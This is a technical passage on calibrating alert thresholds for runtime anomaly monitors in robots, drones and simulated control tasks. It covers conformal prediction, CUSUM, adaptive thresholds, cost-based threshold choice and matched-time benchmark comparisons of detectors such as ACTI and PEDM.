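| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
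| Uncertainty only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Both, with cruder uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Combining the two signals reduced failures to 20%, from 28% with the better single signal. Success rose by only one percentage point, so most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts. That is a good trade if a dropped block is dangerous, but not if it only wastes time. The comparison is not entirely even, because the uncertainty-only filter learned from 1,500 successful runs and the combined filter from 3,000 mixed ones. When the uncertainty measure did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty (last row), there were slightly fewer failures, but more than a quarter of the attempts were unfinished.

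Finally, Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower. They recorded the actions from 50 attempts that had made the tower collapse and replayed them under each filter. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays when the filter used only known failures, compared with 8% when it also used uncertainty. The combined filter overrode 19% of the actions, and the simpler one overrode 8%. The difference in collapse rates is large, but the tower always had the same arrangement of blocks and the calibration set contained only 30 runs.

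The filter does not guarantee safety. Calibration limits how often familiar transitions exceed the threshold, but not how many dangerous ones stay below it, and the learned value function can also be wrong. Vakalis found that ensemble disagreement in world models ranks prediction errors well only near the training data, which suggests that it may be least informative in the distant futures where the filter relies on it most. The filter also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. Its "dynamics check" compares forecasts with learned limits, not with the robot's observed motion, so it has no residual and, like the Lyapunov density model, can't account for a fault such as a rotor cracking in flight.

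## Setting the alert threshold

Two monitors that compute the same scores can behave very differently if their thresholds differ. AUROC, the measure in most of the experiments so far, involves no threshold, but a monitor on a working drone needs one. Engineers usually have to choose it from normal runs alone, because they have few recordings of faults.

### Ranking normal scores

The simplest method collects scores from normal runs outside the training data, sorts them and takes a high quantile. With 600 scores and a target false-alert rate of 5%, the 95% quantile is the 570th score in increasing order. This is very slightly too low, because a new normal score has a 31 in 601 chance of exceeding it, or 5.2%. Conformal prediction corrects for this by taking the score of rank

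$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration scores, $\alpha$ is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $601 \times 0.95 = 570.95$, so the threshold is the 571st score.

The proof needs only one assumption, which is that the 600 calibration scores and the new normal score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 601 scores is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 601 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top 30, which has a probability of 30/601, or 4.99%. The scores can have any distribution, and the model behind them can be a poor one. (If scores can tie, the monitor should alert only above the threshold, not at it.)

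The rule needs $n \ge (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ scores (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025, *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*), which means at least 19 for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer scores, the required rank is higher than $n$, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never alerts.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. The share of normal scores below the threshold varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With 600 scores, the actual false-alert rate is between 3.4% and 6.9% for 95% of calibration sets. With 60 scores, the range is roughly 1% to 12%.

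An average false-alert rate can also hide large differences between operating conditions. Suppose nine in ten of a drone's normal steps are in calm air and one in ten are in strong wind. False-alert rates of 1% in calm air and 41% in wind average out to 5%, so the guarantee holds even though the monitor is too unreliable to use on windy days. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for vehicles that may turn left, turn right or go straight at a junction. They calibrate each mode separately, which gives a guarantee for each one but requires enough calibration data for the rarest.

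### From steps to flights

A drone that takes 10 steps per second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so a false-alert rate of 5% per step produces 1,800 false alerts an hour. The average number of normal steps before an alert is the inverse of the false-alert rate. At a 5% rate, that average is 20 steps, or two seconds. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) uses this relation to tune its detectors.

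For an average of one false alert every ten hours, the engineer needs $\alpha = 1/360{,}000$. The conformal rule requires about 360,000 exchangeable calibration scores at this level, and with the minimum number, the threshold is the highest score. If the residual is two-dimensional and exactly Gaussian, the chi-square formula gives a threshold of 25.6 without any calibration data. But this threshold depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the Gaussian assumption is least reliable.

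The 360,000 steps in ten hours of flight do not produce exchangeable scores. A one-second gust raises ten scores in a row, and reordering the steps at random would break up that cluster. The scores also change systematically during a run. Mittag and colleagues found that the errors of learned models typically rise near contacts and towards the end of an episode. Dependence between steps makes false alerts come in bursts and makes the actual false-alert rate less certain, since 360,000 steps may include only a few hundred separate gusts.

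The usual remedy is to treat each flight as one unit. The engineer records the highest score in each normal flight, $M_i = \max_t S_{i,t}$, and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. With 600 flights, the threshold is the 571st smallest maximum, and a new normal flight has at most a 5% chance of containing a false alert. The steps within a flight can depend on each other in any way, as long as the flights are exchangeable. Hsu and Tsukamoto also calibrate on the largest model error in each run, but they use the result to design a cautious controller, not to trigger alerts.

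If each flight lasts three minutes, there are 20 flights an hour, so a 5% rate per flight means about one flight with a false alert every hour. Reducing that to one every ten hours requires $\alpha = 0.5\%$ and at least 199 calibration flights, which take about ten hours, the same as before. The assumption is now much more plausible, but it still fails if all the calibration flights took place in the same week of good weather, or if later flights are longer, because a longer flight has more chances to produce a high score.

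The guarantee holds even if the monitor ends a flight early when it alerts. A monitored flight is the same as an unmonitored one until the first alert, and that alert already determines whether the flight counts as a false alarm.

A limit on each flight's highest score can be too strict when a few high scores are harmless. Seo and colleagues allowed up to 5% of the steps in a familiar run to exceed their disagreement threshold. To calibrate a threshold like this, an engineer can find the level that only 5% of the steps in each run exceed, then apply the conformal rule to those levels.

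### Missed anomalies

None of these guarantees covers how many anomalies the monitor catches. A program that produced a random number at every step, regardless of what the drone did, would satisfy the 5% guarantee but catch only 5% of anomalous steps.

Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed rate of correct detections. Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a short code and then reconstruct it from that code and the current state. The networks reconstruct rare transitions much less accurately than common ones, so the detector uses the reconstruction error as its score. To calibrate the detector, they run the policy in its training environment and pool the errors of all five networks. The detector alerts if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold.

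In the algorithm as Prashant and colleagues write it, setting $\delta = 0.05$ puts the threshold at the 5th percentile of the normal errors. They say this guarantees detection of 95% of OOD transitions. The calibration data contain no OOD transitions, so the claim needs a further assumption, for example that OOD errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones. Even then, a single network would alert on about 95% of normal transitions, and random alerts at that rate could match the guaranteed detection rate. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers the false-alert rate to between 75% and 95% of normal steps, but it also lowers the guaranteed detection rate to 75%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alert rate, and they chose five networks to reduce false alerts.

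Their experiments do show that the score itself is useful. In each of four simulated tasks, they ran 1,000 episodes in the training environment, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with changed physical parameters, such as gravity or mass. Each cell gives the AUROC of their detector, followed by the best result from four earlier detectors.

| Task | Overall | Changed parameters | Disturbed actions |
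|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.807 / 0.761 | 0.714 / 0.632 | 0.809 / 0.733 |
| Ant | 0.875 / 0.799 | 0.860 / 0.853 | 0.768 / 0.829 |
| Pendulum | 0.765 / 0.753 | 0.696 / 0.700 | 0.770 / 0.814 |
| CartPole | 0.759 / 0.725 | 0.737 / 0.750 | 0.757 / 0.779 |

The detector has the best overall score in every task, partly because it covers both unfamiliar states and changed environments, while most of the others cover only one. On disturbed actions alone, the time-series detector of Nasvytis and colleagues scored higher in three of the four tasks. These scores are AUROCs, which average over all thresholds, so they don't show whether the guarantee holds.

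A guarantee about missed anomalies requires examples of anomalies. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) could generate them because they used a simulated aircraft. Test pilots fly manoeuvres to measure a new aircraft's dynamics, which are not known exactly beforehand. The simulation therefore drew different aircraft parameters for each run and performed a rudder doublet, one second of rudder to one side and then one second to the other. A run became unsafe when the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before that.

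Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor takes the last three readings and uses a linear model to predict the readings a quarter of a second later. It then computes

$$s(y) = \min_{y_u}\lVert y-y_u\rVert^2 - \min_{y_s}\lVert y-y_s\rVert^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the prediction, $y_u$ ranges over predictions from unsafe runs made a quarter of a second before the limit was reached, and $y_s$ ranges over predictions from safe runs. A low score means that the aircraft is closer to an unsafe example than to a safe one, so this monitor alerts on low scores.

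Feldman and colleagues computed the same score for each of 50 unsafe runs, leaving that run out of the comparison, and set the threshold at rank $\lceil 51(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is the 46th-lowest score. A new unsafe run then has at most a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold and being missed. The arithmetic is the same as for false alerts, but it now limits the rate of missed alerts and not the rate of false ones. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

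Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration on ten data sets and tested the monitor on 500 simulated runs. The measured miss rate stayed below the limit, and the monitor seldom alerted on safe runs. The monitor did noticeably worse without the prediction step. The only alternative that did better compared the predicted sideways acceleration directly with the known 0.5 g limit. That suggests the learned comparison is worth using mainly when no one can write down the safety limit. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is like a random draw from the simulated ones, so it would not apply to a type of failure that the simulation left out.

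### One false-alert budget for two signals

A monitor may raise an alert when either its uncertainty signal or its residual exceeds a threshold. If each does so on 5% of normal steps, the combined false alert rate depends on how often both exceed their thresholds on the same step.

| Rule | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if either is high | 9.75% | 10% |
| Alert only if both are high | 0.25% | 5% |

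If the uncertainty estimate and the dynamics check each raise false alerts 5% of the time, independently of each other, the false-alert rate is $1-0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ when either signal can trigger an alert and $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$ when both are required. In practice, one gust can push a drone into an unfamiliar state and also make the dynamics prediction wrong, so the two signals often rise together. This lowers the "either" rate toward 5% but also raises the "both" rate toward 5%. An engineer who planned for 0.25% could get up to twenty times as many false alerts.

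For the "either" rule, a safe way to divide the budget is to choose rates that add up to it:

$$\alpha_u + \alpha_r = \alpha .$$

Splitting $\alpha$ between the two signals keeps their combined false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, however the signals depend on each other. An equal split of 5% gives each signal 2.5%, which puts both thresholds at the 586th smallest of 600 scores. This is only slightly conservative if the signals are independent, since each could then have a rate of 2.53%.

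The split need not be equal. If a cracked rotor is the main danger and only the residual detects it, the engineer might allow the residual 4% and the uncertainty signal 1%. The thresholds would then be the 577th and 595th scores. The smaller share needs more data, because a 1% rate requires at least 99 calibration scores.

When the signals are strongly correlated, dividing the budget this way makes the monitor alert less often than the budget allows. Calibrating the combined score works better. The engineer chooses the reference values $c_u$ and $c_r$ from one set of normal runs, computes $\max(u/c_u,\, r/c_r)$ on another, and applies the conformal rule to the resulting scores. These scores already reflect any correlation between the signals, so the monitor uses the full budget. The same method works for the "both" rule with the minimum instead of the maximum. In either case, the ratio between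 $c_u$ and $c_r$ determines how the signals share the budget, so the engineer should choose it as carefully as an explicit split.

### Thresholds that follow the task

One threshold rarely suits a whole task. If a drone's residual typically reaches 5 cm during landing and 1 cm in cruise, a threshold high enough to avoid false alerts during landing will miss most faults in cruise.

A time-dependent threshold accounts for systematic changes in the score during a run. The simplest version applies the conformal rule separately at each time step, for example comparing the score at step 40 with the scores at step 40 of the calibration runs. But the guarantee again applies only to single steps, so false alerts accumulate over a flight.

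To get a guarantee for the whole run, the engineer uses one set of runs to estimate the typical score $m_t$ and its spread $w_t$ at each step, and a second set to compute each run's largest standardized score,

$$M_i = \max_t \frac{S_{i,t}-m_t}{w_t}.$$

The monitor alerts when $S_t > m_t + h\,w_t$, where $h$ is the conformal threshold for these maxima. Suppose $h$ is 4, $m_t$ is 1 cm in cruise and 5 cm during landing, and the spread $w_t$ is 0.3 cm in cruise and 1 cm during landing. The alert thresholds are then 2.2 cm in cruise and 9 cm during landing. A fault that raises the cruise residual to 4 cm triggers an alert, but a constant threshold of 9 cm would miss it.

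Clock time works as an index only if every run follows the same schedule. A robot arm that sometimes takes an extra second to reach a cup would make contact while the monitor still applied the strict threshold for free motion. Measuring progress by task phase or distance to the target solves this problem, but it adds another estimate that can be wrong. (A later section reports how much per-step thresholds and smoothing changed measured results.)

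### Evidence from several steps

A monitor can also reduce false alerts by waiting for more evidence. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes stateless tests, which use only the current residual, from stateful tests, such as moving averages and the cumulative sum, which also use earlier residuals.

Averaging nine independent scores cuts the standard deviation of their noise to a third, so the threshold can be much closer to the normal average. Correlation weakens this effect. If each score has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one and the correlation fades geometrically, averaging 90 scores reduces the noise only about as much as averaging 10 independent ones. The average also responds slowly, because a sudden rise affects only one of the 90 values at first. An exponentially weighted average,

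$$A_t = (1-\eta)A_{t-1} + \eta S_t ,$$

needs no stored window and gives the most weight to recent scores. With $\eta = 0.2$, a lasting rise reaches 67% of its full effect after five steps.

For the innovation test, the threshold remains exact when scores are summed over a window, provided residuals at different steps are independent. The sum of five scores with two degrees of freedom each then follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The threshold for a 1% false-alert rate is 23.2, or about 4.6 per step, compared with 9.2 for a single step, so a modest but lasting fault is easier to detect.

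A persistence rule requires several high scores in a row before it raises an alert. Suppose it requires three, and 5% of normal scores are high. If steps are independent, the probability of meeting the rule at a given step is $0.05^3$, so normal scores meet it about 4.5 times an hour at 10 steps per second. But if a high score has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability is $0.05\times0.8\times0.8$, or 3.2%, and normal scores meet the rule more than 1,100 times an hour. The rule also delays every alert by at least two steps and misses brief signals, such as the one from the position sensor offset described earlier.

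CUSUM, the running sum of $S_t-b$ described earlier, has no fixed window and alerts when the sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If a fault raises the average score to $\bar S > b$, the sum grows by about $\bar S-b$ per step, so the detection delay is roughly $\tau/(\bar S-b)$. With $b = 2.5$ and $\tau = 10$, a fault with an average score of 3.5 takes about ten steps to detect, and one with an average of 7 takes two or three.

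Raising $\tau$ lengthens the delay but reduces false alerts, a trade-off that *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) takes as its starting point. The two effects differ in size. If normal scores are independent and follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, the false-alert rate at high thresholds falls in proportion to $e^{-\theta\tau}$, where $\theta$ solves

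$$\frac{e^{-b\theta}}{1-2\theta}=1 .$$

For $b=2.5$, the positive solution is about 0.186. Raising $\tau$ from 10 to 20 therefore doubles the delay and cuts false alerts to about a sixth.

No exact formula gives the CUSUM threshold for a chosen false-alert rate. Murguia and Ruths approximate it using the average run length. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) instead sets the threshold to a quantile of the detector's output on normal data. In a test that split about 13,600 recorded outputs into tuning and test data 10,000 times, the median false-alert rates almost exactly matched the targets. At each target, fewer than 5% of the splits missed by more than the allowed margin. All the outputs came from a single sequence, however, so the test does not show whether the threshold would keep the false-alert rate near its target on another day.

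Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, combined conformal ranking with CUSUM. They first convert each score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. Small p-values mean unusual inputs. To combine $N$ of them, they compute

$$\prod_{k=1}^{N}\varepsilon\,p_k^{\varepsilon-1}$$

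and average this product over all $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Ten p-values of 0.01 give about 9.8 million, while ten of 0.5 give 0.03. If the p-values were independent and uniform, the expected product would be 1, and it would reach 100 at most 1% of the time. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that successive camera images do not meet this condition, so they use the product as a score without a guarantee.

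One version of their detector reconstructs each image ten times, computes the product for those ten reconstructions and applies CUSUM with $b=6$ to its logarithm. The other uses the last ten images and a plain threshold. They chose a window of ten images because the correlation between scores dropped below 0.1 for images more than nine frames apart.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both versions of the detector on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, and it had trained only in light rain. In one episode with heavier rain, its error grew to almost nine metres and the car hit the obstacle. Over 200 episodes, 92 of them with unfamiliar rain, both versions took less than a second on average to detect the rain and raised very few false alarms. The researchers had searched for settings with an average delay below 25 frames and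 fewer than two false alarms, so the results partly reflect that search, which an engineer with only normal runs could not carry out.

### Thresholds that adapt

Normal conditions change over a machine's life, and a threshold from last summer may cause constant false alerts in winter. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that keeps correcting itself. Applied to a monitor, it alerts when the score exceeds the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the calibration scores and then updates

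$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an alert and 0 otherwise. An alert lowers $\alpha_t$ and so raises the threshold, while a quiet step lowers the threshold slightly. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, 19 quiet steps offset one alert. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the threshold less steady.

Gibbs and Candès prove that over $T$ steps,

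$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With the settings above and $\alpha_1=\alpha$, the right-hand side is $191/T$. After an hour at 10 steps per second, the share of steps with an alert must lie between about 4.5% and 5.5%. The result requires no assumptions about the data, not even exchangeability. In the paper's tests on share prices, the method's error rate stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed rule failed for some companies.

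The guarantee on the alert rate holds for all data, including data from a drone with a broken rotor. Suppose a rotor breaks and every later score is higher than all the calibration scores. The monitor alerts on 11 steps in a row, which brings $\alpha_t$ below zero and makes the threshold infinite. After about ten steps without an alert, it alerts again, and it soon settles into one alert every 20 steps, the same rate as in normal flight. The first burst is a clear warning, but it is useful only if the control system responds to it.

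A slow fault may not even cause a burst of alerts. Suppose a bearing wears out and raises the residual by 0.01 a minute from a normal level of 1.0, while the monitor recalculates its quantiles from the last ten minutes of scores. The threshold lags the residual by at most about 0.1. After five hours, the residual is four times its normal level, but the monitor still alerts on roughly 5% of steps because the threshold has risen with the residual.

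An engineer can cap the adapted threshold at its original value or add an alert for when it has moved too far. Updates can also be restricted to flights that an inspection has confirmed as normal. Each precaution reduces the method's ability to follow harmless change, because the scores alone do not show whether a change is harmless.

The same update is safer when it controls a margin instead of an alert. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses it in a safety analysis based on a learned world model. An error there means the true outcome fell outside the predicted range, and the update then widens later ranges. This makes a planner more cautious if it must keep the whole range clear of obstacles, whereas an alert monitor becomes less sensitive after the same update.

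Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, a preprint, also adapt a margin. Their controller predicts how far each action would leave the machine inside its safety limits, and it accepts only actions whose predicted distance is at least as large as the current margin. The margin is a quantile of past prediction errors. In the standard method, every error counts the same, whether the machine stayed safe or crossed the limit by a long way. Wu and colleagues replace $\mathrm{err}_t$ with

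$$L_t = \mathrm{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the severity of any violation, from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets its weight. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=5$, a violation of severity 0.8 gives $L_t=5$ and moves the quantile level about five times as far as a harmless error.

The update forces the long-run average of $L_t$ to equal $\alpha$. When the machine violates a limit, its prediction error must have exceeded the margin, so each violation adds at least 1 to the sum of $L_t$. The share of steps with a violation is therefore at most $\alpha$. Each violation also adds $\beta c_t$, so the average severity per step is at most $\alpha/\beta$, or 0.02 in the example. Both bounds assume that the controller can always find an acceptable action, which in practice requires a fallback such as hovering or braking.

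Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems for 10,000 steps each, with goals that rewarded the controller for leaving the safe region. These are some of the results for MountainCar, where a car must climb out of a valley. Lower is better in the last three columns. The paper scales the values in those columns for display, except for the share of steps.

| Method | $\alpha$ | Steps in violation | Average severity | Task cost |
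|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.007 | −1.88 |

At the same $\alpha$, the cost-aware method reduces violations by about two thirds or more, but it performs the task somewhat less well. However, the standard method with $\alpha=0.01$ beats the cost-aware method with $\alpha=0.1$ in all three columns, so much of the gain may come from being more cautious overall, which an engineer could also achieve by lowering $\alpha$. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal task performance.

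### Choosing a rate from the costs

None of these methods determines what the false-alert rate should be. That depends on the cost of a false alert $C_F$, the cost of a missed anomaly $C_M$ and the share $\pi$ of cases that are anomalous. If $F(h)$ is the false-alert rate at threshold $h$ and $D(h)$ is the share of anomalies detected, the expected cost per case is

$$(1-\pi)\,C_F\,F(h) + \pi\,C_M\,\bigl(1-D(h)\bigr).$$

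Let $f_0(s)$ and $f_1(s)$ be the probability densities of a score $s$ for normal and anomalous cases. Alerting at that score costs $(1-\pi)f_0(s)C_F$ in false alerts and saves $\pi f_1(s)C_M$ in missed ones, so it is worthwhile when

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}.$$

Suppose one flight in 1,000 develops a fault, an unnecessary landing costs £100 and a missed fault costs £20,000. To minimise the expected cost, the monitor should alert when the score is at least about five times as likely under a fault as in normal flight. If each flight's score has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in normal flight or 3 with a fault, the best threshold is 2.04. This threshold causes false alerts on 2.1% of normal flights and misses 17% of faults. The expected cost is about £5.40 per flight, compared with £20 without a monitor.

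Only about one alert in 26 is real at this threshold, because faults are so rare. This is still the cheapest policy, but a pilot who sees so many false alarms may start to ignore them, which would change the costs. A cheaper response to alerts would allow a more sensitive monitor. If the aircraft slowed down after an alert, at a cost of £10, the best threshold would fall to 1.27 and the monitor would alert on 10% of normal flights.

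The density $f_1$ and the anomaly rate are usually guesses, so an engineer can calculate the threshold for several plausible values and check how much it changes. In the example, if faults were ten times as common, the threshold would drop from 2.04 to 1.27. It would drop by the same amount if a response cost a tenth as much.

When damage grows with the delay in detection, the harm from waiting replaces the harm from a missed anomaly in the choice of threshold. In the CUSUM example, delay grows in proportion to $\tau$, while false alerts fall in proportion to $e^{-0.186\tau}$. The $\tau$ that minimizes total harm therefore rises only with the logarithm of the harm from a false alert. Doubling that harm raises the best $\tau$ by $\ln 2/0.186$, or 3.7, which delays detection of the fault with an average score of 3.5 by about four steps. A four-step delay matters more near an obstacle, so a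 monitor with access to the drone's position could use a lower threshold there.

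## How well the detectors work in controlled comparisons

Researchers often test a detector by starting a fault partway through a simulated run and checking whether the scores are higher afterwards. This can make a detector look effective when its scores would have risen anyway. For example, if the fault starts just as landing begins for the drone whose residual is normally 1 cm in cruise and 5 cm during landing, every later score is higher than every earlier one. The AUROC is then 1 even if the fault has no effect.

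### Comparing a run with its clean twin

To measure how much detector scores drift during a normal run, Mittag and colleagues labeled the later part of fault-free LunarLander runs "anomalous". A detector whose scores don't drift should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these labels. A detector that estimates how fast a trajectory moves away from similar normal ones had an AUROC of 0.812. Five others, including ensemble disagreement and PEDM (which compares the observed state with sampled predictions), had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. A detector of rare states had an AUROC of 0.376 because its scores tend to fall during a normal run, so the usual test underrates it.

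Their solution is matched-time evaluation, which pairs each faulty run with a clean run that has the same controller and random seed. The faulty run's scores after the fault begins count as anomalous, and the clean run's scores at the same time steps count as normal. Averaged over nine kinds of anomaly, the trajectory-divergence detector's AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.539, which is close to chance, while PEDM's dropped from 0.935 to 0.874.

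The twin runs are matched in time, but their states can differ. A fault can push the lander into a state it would never have reached otherwise, and the measure then includes the detector's response to that new state. Drift can also still hide a fault, because AUROC compares each anomalous score with all the clean scores from the same stretch of the run. For example, a fault that raises the drone's cruise residual to 4 cm still ranks below a normal landing residual of 5 cm.

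Recording length can mislead in a similar way. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) tested ways to find defective robot demonstrations, in which the arm drops a bowl. After a drop, the arm kept moving until the 500-step limit, so its total path length identified the defective recordings with an AUROC of 1.000. Cutting every recording to 324 steps, the length of the shortest successful one, reduced the AUROC to 0.500, although 91% of the drops happened before that step.

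### Fifteen detectors on six tasks

The most extensive comparison with matched-time evaluation is a November 2026 preprint by Mittag and colleagues. They tested fifteen detectors on LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of Breakout. They trained ten controllers for each task and fitted the detectors separately for each controller. They used 30 normal runs from each controller for fitting, 20 for estimating the typical score at each step, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for testing. Faults began a third of the way through a run. They counted each controller as one observation when calculating confidence intervals, because runs of the same controller are not independent.

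The strength of an anomaly can also favour one detector over another, so Mittag and colleagues chose the strengths without looking at any detector's results. For each pairing of a task and an anomaly, they measured how much the anomaly changed the run and set five levels, from about 20% to 100% of the largest effect they could produce. They dropped pairings where they could not set these levels, for example because a stronger setting had a smaller effect. They kept 39 of 54 pairings, including all six tasks for four anomalies: added sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a shift in the readings that also makes them more variable, and a stuck actuator.

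The table gives averages over those four anomalies, all five strengths and all six tasks. The false-positive column shows the share of clean steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Detection delay (steps) | Scoring time per transition (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| ACTI plus state-action occupancy | 0.957 | 13.0% | 15.9 | 1.9 |
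| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Plain forward residual | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| DEXTER with CUSUM | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 | 18,439 |
| Simple statistics of recent states | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| State-action occupancy alone | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 | 0.3 |
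| Error in reconstructing the state | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM on states | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 | 2.6 |
| State density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 | 38 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 14.7 |

Ensemble disagreement ranks ninth, below every detector that checks a prediction against the outcome. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro judged ensembles best in a 2021 benchmark, but they compared only uncertainty estimates, so the two results don't conflict.

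PEDM adds uncertainty to the residual. Its average AUROC is only 0.006 higher than that of the plain residual, which uses a single network, and scoring takes about 350 times as long. PEDM led by 0.014 to 0.023 on the three robots, was about level in LunarLander and Acrobot, and trailed by 0.016 in Breakout.

Detection delays of 11 or 12 steps are only moderately shorter than random scores would produce. Mittag and colleagues set nearly all the thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 5% of normal steps cause an alert. At that rate, random scores would cause an alert about 20 steps after a fault starts, on average. Ensemble disagreement takes longer than that, probably because its false alerts come in bursts with long gaps between them. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alerts but lengthen the delays.

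The threshold rule can matter more than the detector. In their earlier LunarLander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data. PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but its alerts took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334. They attribute the delay to the threshold, because many anomalous scores were higher than their clean counterparts but still below the normal maximum. In the later study, which set the threshold at the 95th percentile, PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps, although the tasks and anomalies also differed.

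### Why ACTI did well

ACTI stands for action-conditioned transition irreversibility. It uses two networks. The forward network predicts the change from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, given the action, and the reverse network starts from $s_{t+1}$ and predicts the change back to $s_t$. ACTI treats each network's errors as Gaussian, with a covariance estimated from normal data, which turns the two predictions into probability densities $q_f$ and $q_r$. It then computes

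$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

The idea comes from the physics of time reversal. A robot's foot touching the ground is hard to predict both forward and backward in time, so both densities should be low and their difference should stay near its usual value. An abnormal transition might affect the two densities differently.

Two further steps turn this difference into a score. The first compares it with its mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at the same time step in normal runs:

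$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

If the difference at step 300 is normally 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, values of 3.5 and 0.5 both give $z_t=3$. The second step averages the last 20 values of $z_t$.

To find out whether the reverse network was useful, Mittag and colleagues tested a version with only the forward network and the same two further steps. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference within the statistical error. Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly but significantly higher, and it alerted 2.2 steps sooner. They suggest two reasons why the reverse network did not help. The comparison with normal runs at the same step may already correct for transitions that are always hard to predict, and the two networks' errors may be closely related because both learned from the same transitions. They recommend the forward-only version, even though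 their original idea was to compare the two directions.

The forward-only version is close to a method that engineers have long used. With a fixed covariance $\Sigma$ and residual $e_t$,

$$-\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\tfrac12\,e_t^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}e_t+\text{constant},$$

which is half the score of the innovation test described earlier, plus a constant. The recommended detector is therefore an innovation test with a learned dynamics model, a correction for the time step and a moving average. (It also reacts to unusually small residuals, because of the absolute value in $z_t$.) It contains no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

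The next table shows how each component changed the results. The first two rows cover medium-strength anomalies, and the others average over all five strengths.

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the last 20 scores instead of using only the latest | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Compare with normal runs at the same step instead of with all normal steps | +0.009 | −16.4 |
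| Give the networks the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Add the reverse network | −0.002 | +2.2 |
| Add state-action occupancy | −0.001 | +4.7 |

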